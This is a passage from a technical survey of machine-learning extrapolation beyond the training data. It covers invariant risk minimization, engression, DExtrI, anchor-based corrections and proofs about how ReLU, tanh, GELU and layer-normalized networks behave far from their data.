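The factor is 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and 200 for a correlation of 0.99. At a correlation of 1 there is no bound. For inputs that do not follow a bell curve, a low correlation does not guarantee a bound. If x₁ is spread evenly around 0 and x₂ always equals x₁², their correlation is 0, yet the additive function x₁² − x₂ is 0 on all the training data and can take any value elsewhere.

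One interaction term is enough to invalidate the conclusion. Adding c(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) to the function in the first example changes none of the three measurements, since the term is 0 whenever either input is 1. But f(2,2) becomes 6 + c, and c can be any number. Data that varies only one input at a time from (1,1) can't reveal the interaction term, however much is collected.

Dong and Ma's theorem allows some interactions, because each fᵢ may depend on a group of inputs. A modeler who knows that two inputs interact can put them in the same group. The distribution of the whole group then has to stay about the same, so the training data must already include the relevant combinations of those inputs. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized, and they note that without some assumption about how the inputs shift, no guarantee is possible even for two-layer neural networks.

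### Features that predict equally well everywhere

Researchers often have data from several *environments*, meaning groups of examples collected under different conditions. For a model that diagnoses a disease from X-rays, each hospital might be an environment. Some features of the image, such as the shape of a shadow on the lung, relate to the disease in the same way everywhere. Others, such as brightness, may relate to it only because one hospital scans its sickest patients on a particular machine. A model that relies on brightness could fail badly at a new hospital.

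Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to find the features of the first kind automatically. The model has two parts. A function Φ extracts features from the input, and a classifier β weighs them to produce a prediction. With Rᵉ(Φ, β) for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ, β), where β must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

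If the best weight for a feature differs between hospitals, no single β can be best in all of them, and Φ has to leave that feature out. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, in practice training replaces the constraint with a penalty for each environment, equal to λ times the squared slope of that environment's loss with respect to β. The penalty is 0 when β is the best choice for that environment.

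*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyzes when this works. In its setup, each example has a label y of 1 or −1, and hidden features follow bell curves whose averages depend on the label. The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the averages and spreads of the environmental features can vary. The trained model's input is a function of all these features. The analysis assumes unlimited data from every training environment, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

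In a small example, one invariant feature averages y in every hospital, while two environmental features average y and 0.5y in hospital A, and 0.5y and y in hospital B. All three features vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, and half the patients are ill. If a feature averages m times y and has variance v, its best weight is 2m/v. For the first environmental feature alone, this is 2 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B, so the feature violates IRM's constraint. But the sum of the two environmental features averages 1.5y in both hospitals and has a variance of 2, so its best weight is 1.5 in both. The sum therefore satisfies the constraint, and using it improves the diagnoses at both hospitals. At a new hospital where both relationships are reversed, using it makes the diagnoses much worse.

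| Features used | Correct at hospitals A and B | Correct at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Invariant feature and the sum | 93% | 47% |
| Sum alone | 86% | 14% |

IRM chooses the model in the middle row over the one in the top row because both satisfy the constraint and the middle one has the lower training loss. Data from a third hospital, where both environmental features average y, would solve the problem, because the best weight for the sum there is 2 instead of 1.5 and no other combination of the two features satisfies the constraint in all three hospitals.

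The general theorem for linear models follows the same pattern. If there are more training environments than environmental features, then, except in rare coincidences, every useful solution that satisfies the constraint ignores the environmental features and is the best classifier for all possible environments of this kind, however extreme. If there are too few environments and their averages are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the truly invariant classifier. For images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far fewer environments than environmental features. If images had a thousand such features, the guarantee would require data from more than a thousand hospitals.

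When Φ can be nonlinear, meeting that threshold no longer helps. With many features, nearly all the examples from one environment fall in a thin region around its average. A flexible Φ can output only the invariant features inside those regions and the environmental ones everywhere else. On the training data, the resulting model is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one and has a penalty close to zero. In an environment whose average is far enough from the training averages, it makes nearly the same predictions as ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss using whatever features help. If the relationships are reversed there, its accuracy can be close to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the same construction makes several related methods fail, including risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in loss between environments.

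The nonlinear theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it, so a network trained with IRM might do better than that model. Still, IRM was meant to give a reason to trust a trained model in new environments, and the theorem shows that a low value of the objective does not provide one.

Experiments from the same period were also discouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets with several environments each, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of objects. A model is trained on some environments and tested on one it has not seen. When they tuned every method with equal care, ordinary training did as well as the specialized methods they tried, including IRM. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, such as λ, without using data from the test environment.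 These results concern the networks and methods of 2020, so they are mostly of historical interest now.

A guarantee is easier to obtain when the modeler knows what changed between environments. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) treats each environment as the result of a known intervention, such as a drug treatment. It assumes that each intervention shifts the average of some hidden variables, that the shifts of combined interventions add up, and that the measurements are a function of the hidden variables. If the training environments are sufficiently diverse, the effect of an unseen intervention is identifiable when that intervention is a linear combination of observed ones. For example, with data on untreated cells, on drug 1 and on drug 2, the effect of giving both drugs is identifiable. The effect of a third drug is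 not identifiable, even if there are only two hidden variables and the first two drugs already move them in every direction, because the data contain no information about where the third drug would move them. Since the theorem assumes additivity only in the hidden variables, it allows nonlinear effects on the measurements, but an interaction between the drugs at the hidden level would still break the guarantee.

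### Noise added before the function acts

Most statistical models add noise to the output of a function:

Y = g(X) + η

Here X is the input, η is the noise and Y is the measurement. Measurements at X = 10 then scatter around g(10) and contain no information about g(12). Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, study what happens when the noise enters before the function does:

Y = g(X + η)

For example, a patient might absorb slightly more or less of a drug than the prescribed dose. If recorded inputs go up to 10 and the noise can be as large as 2, some measurements are values of g at points up to 12. The data therefore contain information about g outside the training support. But η is unobserved, so it isn't clear which point each measurement comes from.

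If g is strictly increasing, the distribution of the measurements resolves this. Suppose g(u) = u², the inputs run from 2 to 10, and the noise is spread evenly between −2 and 2. At any input x, half of the noise values are below 0, so half of the measurements are below g(x). The median measurement at each x is therefore g(x), and the medians give g from 2 to 10. They also make it possible to work out the size of the noise. At x = 5, 90% of the measurements are below 43.56. The median reaches 43.56 at x = 6.6, so 90% of the noise values must be below 1.6. At x = 10, 90% of the measurements are below 134.56, so g(11.6) = 134.56. Higher percentiles at x = 10 give the function up to g(12) = 144.

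Because g is monotonic, each percentile of the measurements can be matched with the same percentile of the noise. If g rose up to 10 and then fell, a measurement at x = 10 could come from positive or negative noise, and the matching would fail. Without the information about the noise, monotonicity would imply only that g(11.6) is greater than 100.

Larger noise helps here because it lets us learn g over a wider range. Noise that follows a bell curve has no upper limit, so in theory we can learn g everywhere. In practice, only about one value in 30,000 is more than four standard deviations above the average, so a finite dataset contains little information about g beyond that. The quantity to predict also matters. With noise of at most 2, the median of Y at x = 12 is identifiable, but the average of Y there depends on g up to 14.

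A model that only fits the average measurement at each input throws this information away. Engression instead trains a neural network T(x, ε) to produce random measurements, where ε is a random number that the computer draws. The training loss is

average of |Y − T(x, ε)| − ½ |T(x, ε) − T(x, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term becomes smaller when the generated values are near the real ones. The second prevents the network from generating the same value every time. With unlimited data, and if the network can represent the true distribution, the loss is smallest exactly when the generated values have the same distribution as the real measurements at every input.

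Shen and Meinshausen prove that if g is strictly increasing, a model that matches this distribution on the training support also predicts correctly outside it. Least squares and fitting percentiles separately do not achieve this under the same assumptions. Shen and Meinshausen also used existing methods to fit a cubic function on inputs from −2 to 2. Outside that range, a linear model continued as a straight line, a forest of decision trees continued as a constant, and a two-layer network with 100 hidden units behaved arbitrarily, even though it had matched the data almost perfectly.

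The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption about the noise, which data from the support can test only in part. Under Y = g(X + η), measurements should scatter more widely where g is steep. In the example, they range from 9 to 49 at x = 5 and from 36 to 100 at x = 8. Equal scatter everywhere would contradict the assumption for a curved g. But ordinary measurement error could grow with x in the same pattern and produce identical data between 2 and 10. The value 134.56 at x = 10 would then be an unusually large error instead of a sample of g(11.6), and the true median at 11.6 could be anything. For quadratic models, Shen and Meinshausen show that engression falls back on a linear fit when the noise does not enter before the function. A linear fit is safer than an arbitrary curve, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate.

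*ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) extends the method to angles such as wind directions. An ordinary loss would treat 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart, so the paper uses distances around the circle instead. It too needs stronger assumptions for extrapolation than for prediction within the support.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) tests engression against an ordinary network trained on squared error and an additive network. Each model was trained only on examples in which at most one input was far from its usual value, and then predicted the rest. The table gives average squared errors divided by the variance of the training outputs.

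| Data (share used for training) | Ordinary network | Additive network | Engression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals in Seoul (10%) | 1.76 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Bike rentals in Seoul (25%) | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Power plant output (10%) | 21.3 | 70.2 | 13.7 |
| Power plant output (25%) | 4.93 | 4.37 | 2.35 |
| Noise from an airfoil (10%) | 4.54 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| Noise from an airfoil (24%) | 2.51 | 11.4 | 6.32 |

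Engression did best in most of the bike and power plant tests, but on the airfoil data its error was more than twice that of the ordinary network. Even where it did best, it was often inaccurate. An error of 13.7 means that a typical prediction for the power plant was off by 3.7 times the standard deviation of the training outputs. *Progression* (2024) notes that no extrapolation method is superior in all applications, because each relies on assumptions that only some data satisfy.

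### Learning interactions from one input at a time

Noise inside the function can also help predict interactions that additive models miss. Suppose two drugs act through the same mechanism, so that the response is g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + η), and all the data come from patients who took only one of them. If 4 units of drug 2 produce the same distribution of responses as 8 units of drug 1, drug 2 must be twice as strong, so taking 4 units of each is equivalent to taking 12 units of drug 1. If the doses of drug 1 went up to 10 and the noise can add the equivalent of up to 2 more units, the single-drug data are enough to determine the response at 12. When g is curved, this response differs from the sum of the separate effects.

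Šola and colleagues build a method called DExtrI on this idea. Their full model contains ordinary additive effects and K interaction terms:

Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖ·x + hₖ(ε))

In this formula, βₖ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, ε is a single random number with a bell-curve distribution, and each hₖ turns ε into the noise for one interaction. The sum of the interaction terms must always increase with ε, for the same reason that g had to increase in engression.

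They prove that if two models in this class produce the same distribution of outputs whenever only one input is active, the models also agree on every combination of inputs within the ranges seen separately. So a model that matches the single-drug data exactly is also correct for the drug combinations. Outside those ranges, the interaction part is still identifiable up to a constant, but the additive part is not.

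The theorem requires noise with no upper or lower limit, so that it eventually reaches every value a combination could produce. Each interaction must involve at least two inputs, and no two interactions may involve the same set. The functions gₖ must be sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, but none may be purely polynomial, and different interactions must respond to extreme values of ε at different rates. These functions are analytic, so continuing them beyond the data is sensitive to small errors. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the distributions and gives no error bound for a finite sample.

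The theorem is consistent with the earlier example of an invisible interaction. If every data point has x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0, adding c·x₁x₂ to a model doesn't change its output on the data. The proof implies that adding this term to a model in the class always produces a function outside the class. The interaction is therefore excluded by assumption, not by the data. The software doesn't enforce all the conditions, as Šola and colleagues acknowledge, so a trained DExtrI model may lie outside the class that the theorem covers.

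They tested it on two large collections of experiments that exposed cancer cells to drugs. In the smaller one, O'Neil, the models learned from 11,856 measurements of 38 single drugs and predicted 358,560 measurements of drug pairs. The other, ALMANAC, provided about 1.4 million single-drug measurements and 2 million combinations. The errors are again in units of the variance of the training outputs.

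| Method | O'Neil | ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Additive network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary network | 2.52 | 0.81 |

DExtrI was clearly the best on O'Neil. On ALMANAC, the additive network did best, and DExtrI was slightly worse than a network with no special structure. Interactions plausibly mattered more in O'Neil, but nobody could have learned this from the single-drug data. On both collections, every method's typical error was close to or above the standard deviation of the single-drug responses, which seems far too large for choosing a treatment.

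The team also predicted how well a small neural network would perform with new combinations of five training settings, such as its size. For each of eight tasks, they had 39 measurements, taken by varying one setting at a time. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven tasks, though its lead over engression was negligible on one of them. On the eighth, its error was nearly twice engression's. They usually set K to 1 because more interaction terms rarely helped, and they note that it is hard to check the choice of K with data that vary only one input at a time.

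### Reference functions that limit the error

Sometimes a modeler has no theory about effects or noise but does have a rough idea of the answer. An engineer might know from an older simulation roughly what a new one should predict. The method in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, mentioned earlier, uses such knowledge to correct a fitted model. Let ‖f − g‖ be the distance between two functions outside the training support, measured as the square root of the integral of their squared difference there. For a reference function, or anchor, a with tolerance δ, the assumption about the true function f is

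‖f − a‖ ≤ δ

The *feasible set* contains every function that stays within this tolerance, or within all the tolerances if there are several anchors. Any two functions in the set are at most 2δ apart, where δ is the smallest tolerance, so every function in it is within 2δ of the truth.

If a fitted model g lies outside the set, the method replaces it with h, the nearest function in the set. For the spring, suppose Hooke's law supplies an anchor of 30 millimeters at 15 newtons, with a tolerance of 3 millimeters. If the fitted model predicts 40 millimeters, the correction moves the prediction to 33. If the true extension is between 27 and 33 millimeters, the new prediction is closer to it than the old one.

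The same is true of whole functions because the feasible set is convex, which means that the straight path between any two functions in it stays inside. Consider the triangle formed by f, g and h. If its angle at h were less than 90 degrees, a small step from h toward f would remain in the set and come closer to g, but h is already the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, which gives

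‖f − g‖² ≥ ‖f − h‖² + ‖h − g‖²

The error after the correction, ‖f − h‖, is never larger than the error before it, ‖f − g‖, and is smaller whenever the correction changes the model. For a single anchor, moving the model by a distance D reduces the error by at least D√(D/(δ + D)) and at most D.

In one test, the target was a decaying oscillation. A polynomial of degree 12, fitted to 100 noisy measurements, had an error of 1.74 outside the training support. The anchor was the constant 0 with a tolerance of 1.2, and the correction lowered the error to 1.15. The formula bounded the reduction between 0.35 and 0.61, and the actual reduction was 0.58. However, predicting 0 everywhere would have given an error of only about 0.47. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the fitted model, but the corrected prediction can still be much worse than the anchor itself.

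Anchors can also come from the data if the modeler assumes a function class. For a known set of basis functions, such as the polynomials up to some degree, the modeler can calculate the largest factor by which an error inside the training support can grow outside it. Multiplying a fitted model's estimated error by this factor gives a tolerance, which lets the model serve as its own anchor. For a sum of 20 polynomial terms fitted on inputs from −1 to 0.9, the factor between 0.9 and 1 is about 610. Even with a factor this large, correcting a second fit in this way reduced its error from 3.51 to 2.00. A less cautious version assumes that errors are equally likely to point in any direction among the basis functions. Its tolerances are much smaller, but they hold only with a stated probability, and only if that assumption is right.

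The method also worked on a model of the Earth's magnetic field along one meridian. Two degree-8 polynomials, fitted to most of the meridian, extrapolated poorly toward the pole. Using each as the anchor for the other cut the error of one by 79% and of the other by 18%. The proof does not strictly apply here because it requires the true function to belong to the assumed class, and the target was a smooth curve through tabulated values, not a degree-8 polynomial.

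Setting the tolerance too high weakens the correction but leaves the guarantee intact, while setting it too low can exclude the truth. For example, if the spring has passed its elastic range and stretches by 38 millimeters at 15 newtons, correcting the fitted prediction from 40 to 33 increases the error from 2 millimeters to 5.

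## Proofs about how neural networks continue beyond their data

The guarantees so far came from assumptions that a modeler chose, such as additivity or a tolerance around a reference function. Someone who trains an ordinary neural network may not choose any such assumptions, but the network still returns a prediction for every input. Its architecture limits how it can continue beyond the data, and the training algorithm determines which of the possible continuations it follows. Mathematicians have proved what that continuation looks like for several common architectures.

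### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values it receives, adds an offset and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network, that function is max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The following network has three units:

f(x) = max(0, −x) + max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1)

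The network's output equals x² at −1, 0, 1 and 2, and differs from x² by at most 0.25 between those points. Suppose training on inputs from −1 to 2 had produced this network.

To the right of 1, the unit max(0, −x) outputs 0 and the other two are active, so the slope is 1 + 2 = 3. To the left of 0, only max(0, −x) is active, so the slope is −1. No unit switches on or off further out, so both slopes stay constant. The network returns 28 at x = 10 and 10 at x = −10, while x² is 100 at both.

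The same calculation works for any ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. The slope far to the right is the sum of input weight times output weight over all units with a positive input weight. The slope far to the left is the same sum over the units with a negative input weight.

In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove more generally that the output of a ReLU network of any depth and width approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. This holds for all possible weights, because a finite network has finitely many corners and its output is straight after the last one. But the theorem doesn't determine where the last corner is. For example, adding 100 max(0, x − 5) to the network above would leave every prediction on the window unchanged and raise the slope beyond 5 from 3 to 103.

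### What training adds

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the training error. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 on every training example has no effect on that error, so gradient descent does not change its weights. The random starting weights may produce a small unit that is active only beyond the edge of the data, but training will not enlarge it by a factor of 100.

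To say more, mathematicians use the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. When gradient descent corrects an error at a training input x′, the prediction at every other input x shifts as well, and the kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly. For each weight, one multiplies the sensitivity of f(x) to that weight by the sensitivity of f(x′), and Θ is the sum of these products. In an ordinary network, Θ changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled random starting weights and infinitely small steps, it stays fixed. Gradient descent on the squared error then ends at a function with an explicit formula. Its average over the random starting weights is

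f(x) = α₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + αₙΘ(x, xₙ)

where x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs and the numbers αᵢ make f match the training outputs. These numbers don't depend on x, so the continuation depends on how Θ behaves as x moves away from the data.

### When a straight continuation is correct

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to analyze two-layer ReLU networks, which have one layer of units followed by a weighted sum. It proves that along any fixed direction from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The gap shrinks at this rate because, in an infinitely wide network, some units have corners arbitrarily far out, but the share with a corner beyond t falls like 1/t.

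Xu and colleagues found in experiments that the predictions of finite networks became straight almost as soon as the inputs left the training data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. This held across different depths, widths and training settings. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is straight along every ray from the origin.

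A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear. If the target is 2x and every training input is positive, 2 max(0, x) fits the data perfectly but returns 0 for all negative inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that the infinitely wide network converges to a linear target everywhere as noise-free examples accumulate, provided that a connected part of the training support contains points in every direction from the origin. With d input dimensions, 2d examples can be enough if they include one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes. A linear model would need only d linearly independent examples, because it cannot bend at the origin.

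The spring measurements don't meet this condition because they use forces from 0 to 10 newtons, which never compress the spring. In the experiments, errors were small when the training inputs covered all directions, but much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs had only one sign.

These proofs depend on where the origin is, because moving the training data and the test input by the same amount changes Θ. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studies training data very far from the origin and a test input close to it. In this setting, the infinitely wide network follows a quadratic function. A ReLU network can curve this way only because infinitely many tiny corners add up to a smooth bend. The proof covers a limit in which all the training data are infinitely far away in one direction, so it has little bearing on practical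 networks. But it shows that the 1/t theorem does not apply to every input outside the support.

### Building the nonlinear step into the architecture

Continuing in a straight line is good enough if the network only has to learn a linear step. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why graph neural networks sometimes extrapolate well on problems that are far from linear. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. The network stores values for each node and updates them repeatedly. To update a node, it applies the same small ReLU network to each of the node's neighbors and combines the results, usually by adding them.

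Suppose the task is to find the shortest distance from a starting town. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly applies the rule

new distance = minimum over neighbors of (neighbor's distance + length of the connecting road)

If a town's two neighbors are 3 and 5 miles from the start, and the roads from them to the town are 4 and 1 miles long, the town's new distance is the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1, which is 6. In a graph network that takes the minimum over neighbors, the small ReLU network only has to learn addition. Addition is linear, so what it learns can carry over to roads longer than any in training. In a graph network that sums over neighbors, the ReLU network also has to approximate the minimum, and that approximation breaks down outside the training range.

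The proof covers the simpler task of finding the largest number of edges at any node. Xu and colleagues show that a network that only adds does not extrapolate well on this task. An infinitely wide one-layer network that takes a maximum learns it exactly, provided all nodes have the same features and the training graphs are varied enough. Rings alone are not varied enough, because every node in a ring has two edges.

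In experiments on both tasks, networks with the right operation built in did better on graphs of new sizes and shapes. Performance also depended on the training graphs. For shortest paths, errors were highest when those graphs had very few or very many edges. In a third experiment, a network predicted how bodies move under gravity. Giving it the gravitational term for each pair of bodies improved extrapolation to new masses and distances, although this term can be calculated from the masses and positions it already had. In all three cases, someone who knew the algorithm or the law supplied the nonlinear part.

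### Other activation functions

Other activation functions lead to other continuations, and the trained weights settle the details.

| Activation function | Continuation far from the data | What the weights determine |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and smooth relatives such as GELU | Straight line | Slope, and where the line begins |
| tanh, sigmoid | Constant | Level, and where the flattening begins |
| Product of N ReLU layers | Polynomial of degree at most N | Coefficients |
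| x + sin²(x), known as Snake | Line plus repeating waves | Slope, and the waves' frequency and size |

GELU is common in transformers, the networks behind language models. A single GELU unit rises in a straight line on one side and approaches 0 on the other, but a network of them can grow on both sides because its units can have input weights of either sign. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a GELU network with 64 units on x² between −3 and 3. Its 34 units with positive input weights gave it a slope of 5.50 far to the right, and its 30 units with negative input weights gave it a slope of −5.93 far to the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of various widths, 14 grew on both sides.

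Networks with tanh or sigmoid units level off because both functions do. Ziyin and colleagues prove this for tanh networks of any depth. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, add a rate for tanh and sigmoid networks with one input. If the training window ends at b, then as x grows,

|f(x) − c| ≤ C e^(−κ(x − b))

for some constants c, C and κ, and a similar formula holds on the left. The proof goes layer by layer. As x grows, each tanh unit in the first layer approaches 1 or −1 exponentially fast, unless its input weight is 0, in which case it is constant anyway. The second layer then receives nearly constant values, and since tanh never magnifies a difference, its outputs also settle exponentially fast. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

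Dakhmouche and Gorji summarize this as convergence near the border of the training data, but the proof is about the limit as x goes to infinity, and C and κ depend on the weights. A unit that computes tanh(0.01x), whose limit is 1, has reached only 0.76 at x = 100. The level at which a network flattens out can also differ from the last value in the data. On the x² task, the sigmoid network of Rocha and colleagues flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is 9 at both edges of the training data.

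Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, analyze networks that multiply the outputs of N ReLU layers. Without offsets, doubling the input doubles every factor and multiplies the output by 2ᴺ, so the network follows a polynomial along each ray from the origin. Wu and colleagues also state that a degree-2 network recovers a quadratic target exactly if the data include a point on each side of the origin along every axis. Those points cannot be enough by themselves because, as in the single-drug data, an interaction term such as x₁x₂ is 0 at all of them. The data must also include points off the axes. Too high a degree also causes failures. Xu and colleagues found that, with z² as the activation function, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic target well but four-layer networks did not, because each additional layer raises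 the degree.

Networks with sine activations are hard to train, although a sine seems the natural choice for repeating data. Shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. Ziyin and colleagues proposed the activation Snake(x) = x + sin²(x) because it never decreases but still includes a periodic term. The linear terms of different units can cancel, as in Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = 2 sin²(x). They prove that for any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function, some sufficiently wide Snake network matches it as closely as desired along the entire number line.

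The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this network. In the original paper's test on a sine, the Snake network continued with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) followed the same setup and found that training often pushed the frequency as high as it could, away from the correct solution. A wave with the wrong frequency soon drifts out of phase with the data, so its predictions can be as wrong as a straight line's.

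### How one normalized layer limits the output

A network that extrapolates in a straight line can output extreme values. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) give the example of a robot arm whose camera sees a brighter image than any in training. If the network controlling the arm responds with an extreme voltage, the arm could become dangerous.

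They first prove that for any infinitely wide, fully connected network with ReLU or a similar activation function, there is a finite training set that makes the expected prediction, averaged over the random starting weights, unbounded as the input varies. For these networks, Θ(x, x′) grows without limit as x moves away, and for large x it is positive whenever x and x′ point in broadly the same direction. If all the training inputs point in broadly the same direction, their contributions cannot cancel along every direction. Unbounded predictions are not always wrong, since a correct fit to the function 2x is also unbounded.

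Layer normalization changes this by subtracting the average of a layer's values from each value and dividing by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 6 become about −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do 100, 200 and 600. The normalized values stay moderate however large the incoming values are.

Ziomek and colleagues prove that if an infinitely wide network has at least one such layer, anywhere, then Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. The limit on predictions follows in two steps. For kernels of this type, |Θ(x, xᵢ)| is at most the square root of Θ(x, x) × Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ), so it is also at most C. The expected prediction is the weighted sum given earlier, so its size is at most

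C(|α₁| + … + |αₙ|)

This number depends on the network's design and the training data but not on x, so it stays the same at any distance. The paper extends the result to almost all popular activation functions.

The limit can be far too high to be useful when two nearly identical training inputs have different outputs, because some of the αᵢ are then very large. The formula printed in the paper is also unsuitable for calculations, because it grows with the square root of the largest training output, whereas doubling all the training outputs doubles the predictions.

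Proposition 3.4 in the paper shows that normalization alone does not produce the limit under every training method. There may be no single limit on the predictions of all the weight settings that minimize a normalized network's training error. The proof constructs a normalized network that can reproduce every function of an unnormalized one. The problem is the same as for the tanh networks with unrestricted weights. A unit placed after the normalization may output 0 on all the training data but not elsewhere, and the training error puts no limit on its output weight. Gradient descent, however, would leave that weight near its starting value.

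A trained finite network may have a calculable limit on the size of its output. In a layer with n units, no normalized value can exceed √n, which is about 11 for 128 units. If every path from input to output passes through that layer, the weights after it determine the output limit. This calculation doesn't require infinite-width theory, but it can't guarantee in advance what training will produce.

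### Tests of normalization

The experiments used finite networks, mostly with two layers of 128 units. On data from a sine, a line and a parabola, the networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. The normalized networks soon leveled off, wherever the normalization was placed.

In the protein test, the models predicted a measure of structural similarity from nine chemical and physical features. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then made predictions for larger ones. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

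| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with normalization before every layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

All the models did about equally well on new proteins of familiar size, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference on large proteins. There, the network without normalization made more extreme predictions. But XGBoost did even worse, although its predictions are bounded because decision trees predict a constant beyond their training data. Avoiding extreme predictions therefore doesn't fully explain the good results here.

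In the other test, networks trained on photographs of people labeled White, Black, Asian or Indian estimated the ages of people labeled "Others". With normalization before the first trainable layer, R² fell from 0.68 on the familiar groups to 0.47 on the new one. On the new group, networks with normalization only before the second layer did worse, and networks with no normalization did worst. This is evidence that normalization helps with an unfamiliar group, but it doesn't test behavior at great distances from the training data, because nobody measured how far away the new faces were in the sense the theorem uses.

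The theorem guarantees that predictions stay bounded, but a bounded prediction can still be badly wrong. On the straight-line data, only the network without normalization continued correctly, and the error of a normalized network grows with every step past the point where it levels off. Ziomek and colleagues make the same point and do not claim to have solved extrapolation.

### Does correct extrapolation require an exact representation?

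A ReLU network can fit both x² and |x| closely on a window, but outside it the network can continue only |x| correctly, because |x| is exactly max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that a system generalizes to an input outside its training data only if the representation it uses there is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. This means that the parts and operations of the two correspond so that they agree on every allowed input by construction.

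Their main argument is that the pattern of failures fits this explanation better than the alternatives. ReLU networks fail on curves but succeed on functions made of straight pieces, whereas too little data or poor training should cause failures on all kinds of functions. Success also requires training data that cover every corner. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data include only three, it cannot learn the other 47.

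For systems with several components, Rocha and colleagues add that a prediction is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to produce it. They tested this on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from a center. One group of networks calculated r exactly and learned only how the output depends on r. The exact step was designed to handle new angles, where the networks' error was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 on familiar inputs. It did not help at new distances, where their error was 4.88, twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks given the raw coordinates.

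The criterion is a good way to predict where an architecture will fail, but it has problems as a general law, and Rocha and colleagues say it is not a theorem. It is close to true by definition if "generalizes" means agreeing exactly with the truth, but it has counterexamples if the word means being accurate enough for some purpose. For example, the polynomial methods of Adcock and colleagues become more accurate outside the support as data accumulate, without ever representing the true function exactly. Rocha and colleagues say that steady improvement with data on a function a network cannot represent would count against the criterion. The wing-weight experiments described earlier showed something close to this, though only near the training data and over a limited range of dataset sizes.

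Checking whether a representation matches the true process is also hard when the process is unknown. Rocha and colleagues suggest searching for an explicit formula. They generated 1,200 points from sin(x² + y²) in a quarter of a ring and ran a search that builds formulas from a list of operations. The search found the exact function and predicted points outside the ring almost perfectly, while six neural networks had average errors above 4. When the researchers removed the sine from the list, the search returned a wrong formula, but it fitted the training data visibly worse, which was a sign that it was wrong. With noisy data this sign could disappear, as it does for the sine and the polynomial T.

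### What infinite-width proofs say about real networks

Far enough from the data, finite ReLU networks become straight and finite tanh networks become constant, whatever their weights. The results about training, however, need infinite width. These include the 1/t rate, the recovery of linear functions and the limit that normalization places on expected predictions.

Those results depend on distance as well as width. The proof that Ziomek and colleagues use guarantees the kernel formula at a given input only if the width exceeds a multiple of the squared size of the units' values at that input. In a ReLU network without normalization, those values grow in proportion to distance, so by this argument an input twice as far away requires about four times the width. A network of fixed width may therefore follow the formula near the data and deviate from it farther away.

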